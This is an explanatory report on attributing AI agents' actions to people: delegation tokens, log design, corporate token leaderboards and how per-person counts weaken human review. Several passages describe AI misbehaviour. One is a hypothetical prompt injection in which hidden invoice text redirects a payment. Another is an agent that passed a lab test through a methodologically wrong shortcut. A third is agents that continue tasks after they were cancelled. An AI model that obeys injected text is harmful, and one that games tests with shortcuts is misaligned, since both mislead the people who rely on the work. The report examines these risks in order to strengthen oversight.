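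### Handing part of the task to a second agent

Suppose agent 7 sends the plumber's invoice to agent 12, which checks documents for several departments. Agent 12 needs to read one kind of document and has no reason to make payments, so its access token is narrower:

```json
{
  "iss": "claims-office-login",
  "aud": "document-store",
  "sub": "j.pike",
  "act": {
    "sub": "document-agent-12",
    "act": { "sub": "claims-agent-7" }
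  },
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": 1794509400
}
```

Pike is still the subject. The outer actor is agent 12, which is doing the work now, and the inner actor is agent 7, which handed the work over. This access token no longer includes permission to pay, and it expires ten minutes earlier. The standard doesn't guarantee either restriction. The login server sets the scope, so the office has to give it a rule.

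Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for controlling agents, gives a simple one. An agent may do only what everyone in the chain before it may do, as well as the agent itself:

authority at step k = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ)

Here p₀ is the person who started the task, p₁ is the first agent, and so on. The symbol ∩ means the permissions that both sides share, so each new agent can remove permissions from the chain but never add any. Suppose Pike and agent 7 may both read claims, read invoices and make payments. Agent 12 may read invoices and, because it also works for the injury department, medical reports. The only permission all three share is reading invoices.

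Without the rule, agent 7 could ask agent 12 for a medical report that Pike isn't allowed to see, and agent 12 could fetch it with its own permissions. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, which long predates AI agents. Reid and colleagues think agents built on language models are particularly prone to it, because developers generally don't train the models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

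### Authority several delegations deep

Tracing two steps inside one office is manageable because the same login server signs everything. But suppose agent 12 asks an agent at the plumbing firm to confirm the invoice, and that agent asks another at the firm's accountants. The accountants' system has to check whether the request started with someone entitled to make it.

Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets one organisation's system check permissions delegated by another. This is partly because no widely used access token contains a chain of delegation that every recipient can verify, and partly because organisations have no shared vocabulary for permissions. If an insurer grants "invoices:read" and its accountants' system uses "ledger.view", a program can't tell whether "ledger.view" gives more access or less.

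The nested actor fields don't solve this. Jones and colleagues tell recipients to base access decisions on the main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The recipient also gets only the latest server's signature, so it has to rely on that server to have copied the history correctly. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard from April, proposes a consistent way to represent delegated actors, which existing standards lack.

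*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several research prototypes that go further, including credentials that use cryptography to prevent anyone further down the chain from widening the permissions. These credentials still depend on every recipient checking them, and some prototypes rely on a language model to choose the right permissions.

A chain can also be genuine but out of date. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can continue after the agent above it has changed its plan, so agent 12 might still be working on a task that Pike cancelled an hour ago. Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping an agent also stop the agents it started, and that systems check authority again at every sensitive action. A cruder option for an insurer is to refuse any payment that depends on authority from outside the company. This would rule out some useful automation,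 but probably not much in an office that handles claims for burst pipes.

### What goes into the log entry

An access token shows what agent 7 was allowed to do, and the log has to show what it did. Besanson proposes six items for every entry:

- the chain from the person who made the request to the current agent
- the planner, which is the agent that chose the action
- the executor, which is the agent that carried it out
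- the tool
- the authority in force at that moment
- the rules that the system checked, with the results

For the wrong payment, the chain runs from Pike to agent 7, which both planned and executed the action. The tool is the payments system, and the authority is the permission to create payments. The checks might include "policy covers burst pipes: passed". If agent 7 had chosen the payment and a separate agent, perhaps with a different owner, had sent the money, the entry would show whether to look for the mistake in the choice or in the sending.

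Besanson also warns of "attribution dilution", in which every step is recorded, but after several handovers nobody can see how a step relates to the person who started the work. To prevent this, the log should keep each agent's entries in full, nested under the entry of the agent that gave it the work. A summary such as "agents resolved claim 55213" would not help an investigator.

An access token can hold only one subject, but this payment used the authority of two people, Pike and Arkwright. Besanson's default is that an action needs the authority of everyone concerned, unless the designer has declared that any one of them is enough. The entry should therefore include the approver and show whether the approval came from a person or a configuration setting.

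The evidence for this design is thin. Besanson ran it on a simulated purchasing task, repeated with 50 random seeds, and it never broke a hard rule as long as the code expressed the rules exactly. This tested whether the system blocks forbidden actions. It is still a matter of judgement whether the six items help a human investigator find the right person, but an investigator tracing a long chain would probably need most of them.

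### Where the trail goes cold

Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which an organisation can identify the agent at fault but fail to trace its action to a person. Agents may share credentials, so that only a general account, such as "claims-service", appears in the payments system. An agent may serve many people without recording whose task it is doing, as when Pike and 20 colleagues all send requests to one assistant in a team chat. Or the agent may have a valid identity that nobody has linked to an owner.

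Shared credentials seem to be common. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% treated agents as independent identities. They also cite an analysis in which software identities outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1. At that ratio, a manually updated register will soon be wrong.

The two groups seem to disagree about how serious this is, but they are mostly describing different situations. Reid and colleagues say that mature standards can already close all three gaps, while Otsuka and colleagues say that more engineering alone won't fix agent identity. Reid and colleagues discuss agents that one organisation controls, whereas the hardest problems in *AI Identity* arise when agents cross from one organisation to another. A claims office that can't trace its own agent's payment probably has a problem that existing standards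 can fix.

Sometimes even a complete record doesn't show a single mistake. One agent might shorten an address, another might match customers by surname because the address looks incomplete, and a third might use that match. Each step is reasonable by itself. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and say the harm can be attributed only to the agents as a group. This is a good reason to assign owners beforehand. The register should also include ownership dates, since the person who owns agent 7 today may not have owned it when it made the payment.

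### Thin identity

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call the link between an AI system's action and a human who may have to answer for it "thin identity". They compare it to the rules that require banks to check who their customers are. In their hypothetical example, a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection. Until someone establishes whose agent it was, a court cannot consider whether that person was careless.

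Arbel and colleagues add that people who might be liable have a motive to keep their agents hard to trace. So the claims office's trace shouldn't depend on employees volunteering information that could count against them.

They don't think thin identity is enough, so they also want "thick identity", which would sort AI agents into stable units with their own goals so that the law could penalise the agents directly. They propose doing this through a new kind of company that humans own and AI agents run. They want it because watching every decision would cost so much that the agents would no longer be worth using. That reason applies to an insurer too, although the insurer doesn't need any of this to work out who should ring a customer.

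### How the Linux kernel does it

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, is a good working example of attribution. Developers propose changes, called patches, by email. Each patch has a "Signed-off-by" line in which the contributor certifies their right to submit the code. Maintainers who pass the patch on add their own lines, so every accepted change includes a short list of the people responsible for submitting it and passing it on.

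*AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, sets out the current rules, which forbid AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line to a patch. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign off the patch and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant may find a bug and write the fix, but it must never send anything itself.

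Until this autumn, the Linux kernel project also asked contributors to disclose the AI tool they used. Its documentation for version 7.0 called for an "Assisted-by" line with the tool's name and the model version. In July, Brauner (2026) argued in *coding-assistants*, a proposed change to the rule, that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and gave readers little information. The project then shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM".

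On 8 October the maintainers agreed to drop the tag altogether. According to LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, or about 10%, had the tag. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash. The human sign-off stays, and maintainers still want to know how a patch came about. They suggested that contributors explain this in the covering letter.

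I think of the two lines as a natural comparison

 because the same people had to add both, yet only the sign-off worked. Maintainers won't accept a patch without a sign-off, whereas leaving out the "Assisted-by" line had no consequences and including it could be embarrassing. An office should therefore have its systems record the agent's identity automatically and not ask staff to declare it. The kernel can manage without the tool's name because a human always sends the patch. In the claims office the agent itself sends the payment, so its identity has to stay in the record.

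The kernel's rules don't require anyone to count how many patches a person signs, and the sign-off makes attribution possible without a count. People can still count them because the records are public, and the news site LWN has long used those records to list the most active developers.

### The smallest record that traces the payment

For the £1,840 that went to the wrong customer, the claims office could manage with one log entry of this kind:

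| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Paid £1,840 on claim 55213, with the payment reference |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 18:47 |
| Agent | Claims-agent-7, run 0412 |
| Authority | Delegated by J. Pike; permission to create payments |
| Approval | T. Arkwright, in person, on approval screen version 14 |

It also needs two lines in a register. One records that the head of claims has owned agent 7 since September, and the other that the operations manager is responsible for version 14 of the approval screen. When the customer complains, the investigator searches for the claim number and finds the entry, which identifies Pike and Arkwright. The investigator then checks the register to identify the head of claims and the operations manager. If agent 7 had handed part of the work to other agents, their entries would appear below its own with the same run number.

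The record can leave out keystrokes, mouse movements, screenshots, idle time, and log-on and log-off times. It can also leave out totals per person, since the number of payments Arkwright approved in November doesn't help identify who approved this one.

The "seconds until approval" field isn't needed to identify Arkwright. It may indicate whether Arkwright read the case, which makes it harder to leave out, but for this payment the screen version is better evidence because version 14 showed no address.

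Explaining the agent's mistake requires more detail, such as which documents it read and what each tool returned. The office can file that material under the run number without adding any employee's name. The names in the log may still need pseudonyms and access controls, because a manager could use even this short record to count approvals.

### Why the named person may not have had control

Strictly speaking, the trace leads to Pike's account. If a colleague used Pike's password, every field would look the same.

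Even if Pike did set the task, the record shows only that the payment was made under Pike's authority. Otsuka and colleagues point out that current methods authenticate the container an agent runs in but can't establish what the agent will do next. If the plumber's invoice contained hidden text telling the agent to send the money to a different account, agent 7 would still have a valid identity, an unexpired access token and a correct chain back to Pike, who knew nothing about the text. Besanson's record is meant to prevent an action from being attributed to a person who did not authorise the chain behind it. That would not protect Pike, who authorised the chain in the morning, before agent 7 had opened the invoice.

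The same is true of the owner. The register lists the head of claims as the owner of agent 7, and it would do so even if only the IT department could switch the agent off. The office has to ask each of them what they could know and do.

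## How throughput metrics differ from attribution

To trace the misdirected £1,840, the investigator searched the log for a claim number and found two names, Pike and Arkwright. A manager could search the same log for Arkwright's name and see that Arkwright approved 150 payments in November.

The investigator's search is an attribution query. It starts from one action and returns the people responsible for it, or at least the people whose part in it someone should examine. The manager's search produces a throughput metric, which is a count of volume over time, such as tokens, actions or approvals per person. It starts from a person and returns a total. In symbols, if L is the log:

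attribution(a) = the people named in entry a, plus the owner listed in the register

throughput(p, T) = Σ v(e), over every entry e in L that names person p during period T

Here v(e) is the amount entry e adds. It is 1 if the manager counts approvals, and the entry's number of tokens if the manager counts tokens.

By this formula, if Arkwright handles twice as many cases of the same kind, equally well, a throughput metric doubles, but the answer to "who approved the payment on claim 55213?" stays the same.

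| | Attribution query | Throughput metric |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A complaint, an error or an audit question | The end of a week or month, or a dashboard that updates all the time |
| Unit | One action | One person over a period |
| Data needed | The entry for that action, and the register of owners | Every entry that names the person; for a ranking, everyone's entries |
| Audience | The investigator and whoever has to repair the damage | The person's manager; with a leaderboard, all the staff |
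| Retention | Detailed entries, for as long as someone might challenge the action | Totals, for as long as someone wants to compare periods |
| Consequence | Someone explains the action and corrects it | Someone gets praise, pressure or a lower score |

A customer may complain a year after a payment, so attribution can require an office to keep detailed entries for a long time. A manager who wants only monthly totals could delete the entries once the software has counted them. Long retention therefore does not indicate that an employer is measuring productivity, although it leaves more entries that someone could count later.

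Nor does every throughput metric amount to productivity surveillance. A manager might count one week's approvals just to plan the Christmas rota.

### Claudeonomics

The best-known throughput metrics of 2026 counted tokens, meaning the units of text that AI suppliers usually bill for, not access tokens.

A Meta employee used company data to build a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by the tokens they consumed, and called it "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's Claude models. The Information reported that it covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250 (cited in Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). High scorers got titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard".

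Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million per employee. The top user consumed 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average, or 108,000 tokens a second, day and night. Nobody reads or types at that speed, so the score mostly reflected how many agents someone kept running. Munis puts the top user's cost at more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter about software engineering, estimates that the staff's total use would have cost $900 million at list prices, and perhaps over $100 million with the discount Meta probably gets.

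Some of this volume was padding. Employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. A few anonymous engineers at Meta told Gergely that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, and that anyone who read the stored prompts could see this. It makes sense that the record of one run would show what an agent was doing, while a monthly total would not.

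The leaderboard closed two days after The Information's report. Its closing message cited "data from this dashboard being shared externally", and Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked. Gergely instead writes that Meta abolished it, and suggests that the company may have noticed the waste. One engineer speculated that Meta wanted heavy use because the records would help train its next coding model, but acknowledged that nobody had said so.

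Claudeonomics was one employee's project, but Meta's own policies gave employees reason to care about their position on it. The company had a separate official dashboard of token use for software engineers, and its head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. In April, however, Bosworth warned that token use did not measure impact, according to 张's Chinese news report *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错*.

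In September Meta removed references to "AI usage" and to employees as "AI Native" from its performance review guidelines, according to UNN's *Meta is imposing its new AI agent on employees*, which relays a report by WIRED. Exame's *Meta desistiu de medir funcionários pela quantidade de IA* (2026) adds that Meta told engineers it would not use token counts to judge their impact. A Meta spokesperson said that the new wording only emphasised the company's existing approach. That is a little hard to believe, because the old wording mentioned AI use by name.

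### KiroRank

A group of Amazon employees built KiroRank, which ranked colleagues by their activity on Kiro, the coding agent involved in the Cost Explorer outage. Users could earn badges that appeared beside their names in the company directory, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026).

Some Amazon staff climbed the company's internal AI leaderboard by giving agents needless tasks. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) describes one employee who did so after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. The employee said they could automate prompts unrelated to their job, and that maximising the volume was "the most fun I've had at work". The article adds that many colleagues asked for the leaderboard back after it closed.

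Amazon closed KiroRank, its AI leaderboard, on 29 May, announcing internally that it had achieved its goal of making people aware of what AI could do. Several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, partly confirmed this when he told staff that the tool had begun with "good intentions" but had pushed up costs as people padded their consumption. HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, citing the Financial Times, quotes him as saying, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The official reason may also be true, since a leaderboard can both make a tool popular and waste money.

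Amazon told reporters that KiroRank was a beta version and "not a formal or approved tool". It also said that only some employees had used it, and that the company measures tokens to understand cost and efficiency but discourages using them to measure developers' productivity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We may be flying blind’*).

Amazon had an official target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and earlier in the year it had begun to track token consumption on internal leaderboards. At first all staff could see the statistics for whole teams. Amazon later restricted access to each employee and their managers, according to HCAMag's *Amazon workers are gaming the AI leaderboard. HR built it*. The company said the statistics would not affect performance evaluations, but one employee told the Financial Times that "managers are looking at it".

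Both could be right. A manager can read the numbers and mention them in a review even if no formal rule feeds them into a rating. Amazon's statements about tracking are harder to reconcile with its other practices. Mediaweek reports that the company says it does not track teams' use of AI tools, while Tech Newsday reports the narrower claim that it does not track use as a performance metric. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) describes an internal document that contradicts the broader claim. The document covers monthly active users, weekly deployments per engineer, and how often engineers produce something or give feedback with AI tools.

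Some employees inflated their token counts with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents that can release software and sort email. A needless task run to raise a score could therefore have effects outside the ranking, and an employee still has to answer for each action the agent takes.

### Inflation without a leaderboard

Token counts can become unreliable even when nobody is trying to come first. A software engineer at Microsoft told Gergely about wasting tokens to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it prototype features that nobody was going to build, and gave it work that would have been quicker to do by hand. Microsoft has said that it does not formally review employees' AI use, but the engineer was fairly new and worried about job security.

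At Salesforce, a business software company, a small program on each employee's screen showed a minimum expected spend on AI coding tools. One week it was $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Staff could also look up any colleague's spending. According to an engineer there, many people used this to find the average and then spent slightly more. If enough people do this, the average rises without any change in the work.

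Gergely compares this to the older practice of judging programmers by lines of code, which rewarded long, repetitive code. Token use is even easier to increase, because an agent can consume tokens overnight.

### What Amazon measured next

Amazon reportedly began using a metric called "normalised deployments". A deployment is the release of a software change into live use. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* describes the metric as showing how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code, but the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* describes it as measuring AI-assisted code that ships, which is a measure of output rather than use.

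The metric was not entirely new. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a company talk, already mentions "normalized production deployments" as the unit in Amazon's calculation of what software costs to deliver. AWS's *Quantifying the Impact of Developer Experience* explains that the unit varies between teams, which is probably what "normalized" means. For small, separate services it is a deployment, and for mobile apps, which release more slowly, it is a completed request to merge a change. Amazon pairs the result with "tension metrics", such as the number of serious faults, so that a team cannot look better just by releasing careless work more often.

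A deployment is better evidence of useful work than a million tokens, because someone had to decide the change was worth releasing. But if Amazon counts deployments for each person, the count is still a throughput metric, since it doubles when an engineer releases twice as much. An engineer could also raise it by splitting one change into three. AWS reports that weekly deployments per developer rose 18.3% in 2024, but this is a company-wide average and doesn't show how much any particular employee deployed.

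### The case for usage metrics

Companies have good reason to count tokens, because tokens can be very expensive. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heaviest corporate users of AI spend $7,500 per employee per month. Uber used up its 2026 token budget in the first four months of the year, and one of its executives, Andrew Macdonald, said the company had found no clear link between its AI spending and successful products. In June, a Meta memo to about 6,000 employees warned that internal AI use would cost billions of dollars in 2026. Until then, individuals and teams could not see or control their own consumption, according to The Decoder.

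Most cost control doesn't require data on named individuals. Meta can forecast its spending and negotiate with suppliers using company totals, and can set team budgets using team totals. Personal limits, however, require a count for each account. Asianet Newsable's *Meta And Microsoft Reportedly Trim Anthropic Reliance* reports that Microsoft's cloud and AI division cut most individual caps from $100,000 a month to about $10,000. But software can enforce a cap and show the running total only to the person spending the money, so a manager needs to see it only when that person asks for more.

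Another purpose is to find tools that nobody uses. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive. An employer that has paid for 40 licences can reasonably ask how many are in use. Tom's Hardware distinguishes adoption from how much people use a tool, and only adoption matters here. To cancel or reassign a licence, the office needs the names on the idle accounts, but it doesn't need anyone's usage total or a ranking of users.

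A token count of zero shows that a tool is idle but not why, and even a list of the people who aren't using it won't show the reason. Amazon's developer-tools team found out by talking to developers, according to a talk published by IT Revolution. Some had misunderstandings about cost, security or how their jobs would change.

The strongest case for recording names with usage data is that it helps good practice spread, because people need to know whom to ask. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, built a token leaderboard in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talked to the biggest spenders to find out what they were doing. He has since renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. He told Gergely that cost per token was a more useful measure than total spending, because the developers with the most expensive tokens were doing interesting,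 in-depth work.

Thawar is judging his own system, but the method is sensible. The number leads to a conversation in which anyone who has wasted tokens would have to explain it. An office could also ask for volunteers to share their methods. If Pike has found a good way to make an agent compare addresses before it pays, colleagues can learn it at a Monday meeting, whereas Pike's token total wouldn't have revealed it.

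### Figures that are hard to classify

Suppose the claims office's AI supplier itemises its bill by user, and November's bill shows £212 for Pike. This is a throughput metric, because it covers one person over a month and would double if Pike set twice as many tasks. The breakdown is for billing, not monitoring, but the finance department needs only the total to pay the bill. It needs Pike's line if Pike has a personal budget or someone queries a charge. Answering a query about £40 charged on a Tuesday night requires attribution, which means finding out which agent ran up the charge and on whose task.

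An error rate per owner measures quality, not throughput or attribution. If the head of claims owns agent 7, which took 20,000 actions in November and got 30 of them wrong, the rate is 0.15%. Although the rate combines two counts, it isn't a throughput metric, because doubling the work at the same quality leaves it unchanged. It isn't attribution either, because it doesn't start from an action. It can still be unfair to a person, since someone whose agent reads smudged handwriting will have a worse rate than someone whose agent looks up policy numbers. It makes more sense to calculate the rate for each agent and consult the register when an owner needs to fix something.

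The share of actions reviewed can mean two things. Staff in the claims office review 300 of the 12,000 actions a day, or 2.5%, which describes the office's oversight without identifying anyone. If Arkwright handles 150 of the month's 6,000 approvals, that share is also 2.5%, but it is a throughput metric expressed as a percentage. It would almost double if Arkwright handled twice as many approvals. A dashboard column headed "review share" could contain either figure.

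A security alert on unusual volume depends on a throughput metric, the count of actions per account. If the agents working for Pike usually take about 300 actions a day and suddenly take 9,000 in an hour, a thief may have the credential or an agent may be stuck in a loop. After the alert, the security team needs attribution to find out which copy of which agent took the actions and who delegated authority to it.

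Shopify has similar "circuit breakers" that cut off access when a person's spending jumps within a day, and the person can restore it if the jump was deliberate. Thawar says they have caught runaway agents and exposed faults in the company's own systems. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) reports that Meta also plans automatic alerts for unusual spending, as part of a platform that tracks workers' use in real time. With alerts, no one has to look at the counts on an ordinary day. But if a manager adds an alert for unusually low volume, the same software will report who is working slowly.

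### When the same number has two uses

The same count can therefore serve a new purpose without being calculated differently. Jake Paul, an analyst quoted by SHRM, a human resources association, warns that an informal leaderboard can quickly become a team target and then part of a performance review. The law sets some of the limits on such reuse, but an office can recognise a change of purpose by asking what prompted the count, who will see it and what will happen afterwards to the person whose work was counted.

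Suppose several reviewers were ill on 12 November and Arkwright approved 90 payments that day, twelve times the usual number. An investigator looking into the £1,840 payment has good reason to check that count, because it helps show whether Arkwright had time to read the case. The investigation started from one action and needs only one person's count for one day. The 90 approvals help to excuse Arkwright and suggest that whoever managed the queue should explain the workload.

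In a monthly ranking, the same 90 approvals would make Arkwright look like one of the office's best reviewers. Spending only 11 seconds on the payment to the wrong customer would improve Arkwright's position.

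## Why counts of actions per person weaken oversight

A monthly ranking by approvals favours reviewers who spend little time on each case. People have limited attention, so if an employer counts one part of their work and ignores another, they shift their effort to the part that is counted. An employer who scores staff on actions or approvals will therefore get more of them, with less checking behind each one. People who review in a hurry catch fewer mistakes, and the amount to review grows as agents do more.

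It is hard to dispute that staff attention is limited. The claims office's 40 employees have a total of 19,200 working minutes in an eight-hour day, and a minute spent on one claim can't be spent on another. The other steps in the argument are less obvious.

### One reviewer, two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure and reward output. They answered that most jobs combine work that is easy to measure with work that isn't. A school can measure a class's test scores more easily than its curiosity, for example, and critics of paying teachers by test results feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out.

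A simple version of their model fits a reviewer. Let v be the time a reviewer spends getting through cases, and c the time spent checking them. The reviewer gets a fixed salary β plus a reward α for each unit of v. The work costs the reviewer some effort, C, which depends only on the total time. The reviewer's net gain is then:

U = β + αv − C(v + c)

Suppose the reviewer moves one minute from checking to volume. The total time stays the same, so C doesn't change, but the reward goes up by α. The same is true of every further minute, so a reviewer who wants the largest U keeps going until c = 0. The size of α affects how long the reviewer works but not how they divide the time, so in this model even a tiny reward for volume eliminates checking.

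If α = 0, moving the minute makes no difference to the reviewer, who may as well divide the time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people are happy to work up to a point without extra pay, so a reviewer on a fixed salary still does a reasonable day's work.

Let B(v, c) be the value of the work to the employer, and suppose that approvals without any checking are worthless, so B(v, 0) = 0. Any positive α then leaves the employer with nothing of value, while α = 0 leaves it with something, so the employer does best by not rewarding volume. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor when the homeowner can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. The result holds even if the homeowner can measure punctuality perfectly.

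Checking collapses completely only under some strict assumptions:

- A minute of checking is exactly as tiring as a minute of getting through cases.
- Nobody measures or rewards checking.
- The reviewer gets nothing from checking for its own sake, such as pride in the work or relief at not having to explain a bad payment later.
- It is possible to approve a case without checking it.

An office where reviewers can click "approve" on an unread claim meets the last of these. The assumption about pride and relief is the least realistic, and relaxing it changes the result. Suppose the working day is fixed at eight hours and, after c hours of checking, another hour of checking is worth 6 − c to the reviewer, in the same units as α. The reviewer will check until 6 − c equals α. With no reward for volume, the reviewer checks for six hours a day. A reward of 2 reduces this to four hours, a reward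 of 5 to one hour, and a reward of 6 or more to none. Conscientious people therefore check less as the count matters more, rather than stopping as soon as someone counts their approvals.

Accountability can help because a reviewer who expects to explain a bad approval has a reason to check even when checking doesn't improve their score. But if mistakes seldom come to light, that reason may be weak compared with a ranking that comes out every month.

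The reward can be money, a good position on a dashboard, or praise in a performance review, and the employee only has to expect it. The Microsoft engineer who wasted tokens to avoid looking idle expected the count to matter, although Microsoft said it did not formally review it.

Scoring each reviewer's checking as well would not solve the problem, because a monthly score would mostly reflect chance. Suppose that 2% of the payments the agents escalate are wrong. Arkwright's 150 cases a month would then contain about three wrong payments, and a reviewer who catches two of them may only have been unluckier than one who catches three. The office's 6,000 cases would contain about 120, enough to show whether the reviewers as a group are catching them. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, in general, the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the case for rewarding the other parts.

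This is a theory, but it fits some familiar practice. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers use piece rates, which pay for each item made, less often than one might expect, and that those that do often monitor quality carefully. Staff at Meta and Amazon padded their counts on leaderboards, which also fits the theory, although those counts rewarded consumption and nobody measured how much checking the staff gave up.

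### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The multitask model offers one explanation of why these counts weaken oversight. Before anyone rewards approvals, a reviewer who has approved many claims has probably also read many, so the count is a fair sign of useful work. Once approvals are rewarded, reviewers can raise their counts by reading less. The count is still accurate, but a high one may now be a sign of careless work.

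Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb that doesn't predict how quickly a measure will become unreliable. That depends on how easily people can raise the number without doing the work. A count of payment approvals is easy to inflate because someone can approve a payment in a second, while a correct payment to the right customer is hard to fake.

### Agents per person

Employers that use many agents have another tempting number, the number of agents each employee can supervise. Robotics researchers call it fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from how long a robot can work usefully without attention and how much attention it needs when its time is up. For agents, the formula is:

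agents per person = (unattended time + review time) / review time

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of review, one person can supervise (20 + 4) / 4 = 6 agents. If the review takes 1 minute, the same person can supervise (20 + 1) / 1 = 21. The supervisor is busy all the time in both cases, but spends a quarter as long on each review in the second.

Review time can fall for good reasons. If a screen showed the customer's address next to the bank details, Arkwright wouldn't need to open the file, and the office could fairly count the extra agents as an improvement. But the number of agents would rise just as much if Arkwright stopped opening the file and approved on the surname alone.

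Olsen and Goodrich wanted designers to reduce the effort of supervision without making the robots worse at their task. One of their ways to measure fan-out is to give a user more robots than they can handle and count how many are working above an acceptable standard at any moment. This partly protects the measure, because a robot that has stopped in front of a tree doesn't count. They also warn that a robot may look effective while speeding into a dead end. Similarly, an agent that pays the wrong customer looks as effective as one that pays the right customer until somebody complains.

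Researchers can't easily observe how hard someone is thinking, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use the equation in reverse and calculate interaction effort from the measured number of robots. That makes sense in a laboratory with a clear task. An office that did the same might conclude that its review screen was excellent because an employee had 21 agents, when the employee had stopped reading the screen.

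The formula also makes large numbers of agents look easier to supervise than they are. Olsen and Goodrich note that interaction takes more effort as fan-out rises, because the supervisor has to remember what each robot was doing. If every additional agent adds 15 seconds to each review while the reviewer works out which case it is, the estimate of six agents falls to five, but the estimate of 21 falls to about eight. Someone who still has 21 agents running must be leaving some of them idle or skipping part of the review.

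### Whether more agents mean more review

More agents do not always mean more work for their supervisor. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reports on a study of people who commanded swarms of robotic vehicles. The researchers estimated the commanders' workload throughout their shifts, and only 3% of the estimates showed overload. Adams, who led the work, concluded that the number of robots may matter less than earlier theories suggested. Commanders were overloaded most often when they had to generate several new tactics or check which vehicles were available to launch.

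Making decisions tired these commanders. The workload of an office's reviewers also depends on the decisions they have to make. If the claims office doubles its agents' actions to 24,000 a day and keeps its rules, escalations double from 300 to 600. If it also improves the agents so that they escalate half as often, the reviewers have no more to decide than before, but a larger share of the work goes ahead without them. A count of agents or actions per person is therefore a bad measure of supervision even when nobody manipulates it.

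Checking how an agent reached its result takes much more work than approving its next step. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites an experiment in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. At an ordinary reading speed, auditing the answer to this one trivia question would take half an hour.

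Passi and Singh, whose report comes from the research institute Data & Society, did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the result fell within the test's tolerance and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had done the task.

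A throughput metric would count the fly analysis as one completed task and give the researcher who found the error no credit for the time spent finding it. The case shows that a reviewer who looks only at results can miss a fault that will matter next time, when the chosen fly may be unusually slow. It is a single case from a laboratory whose job is to find such errors, so it doesn't show how common they are.

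In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with the code the agents produce. Although 83% said that agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Both can be true because an agent can save a developer hours of typing and still leave them with the hardest part of the job.

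### How well people review under load

People who face one request after another may stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this approval fatigue. They connect it with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mental overload makes this worse because overloaded people rely on shortcuts. A reviewer might reason that an agent that has been right all morning is probably right now. That is a reasonable guess about any one claim, but a reviewer who relies on it is likely to miss the claim that is wrong.

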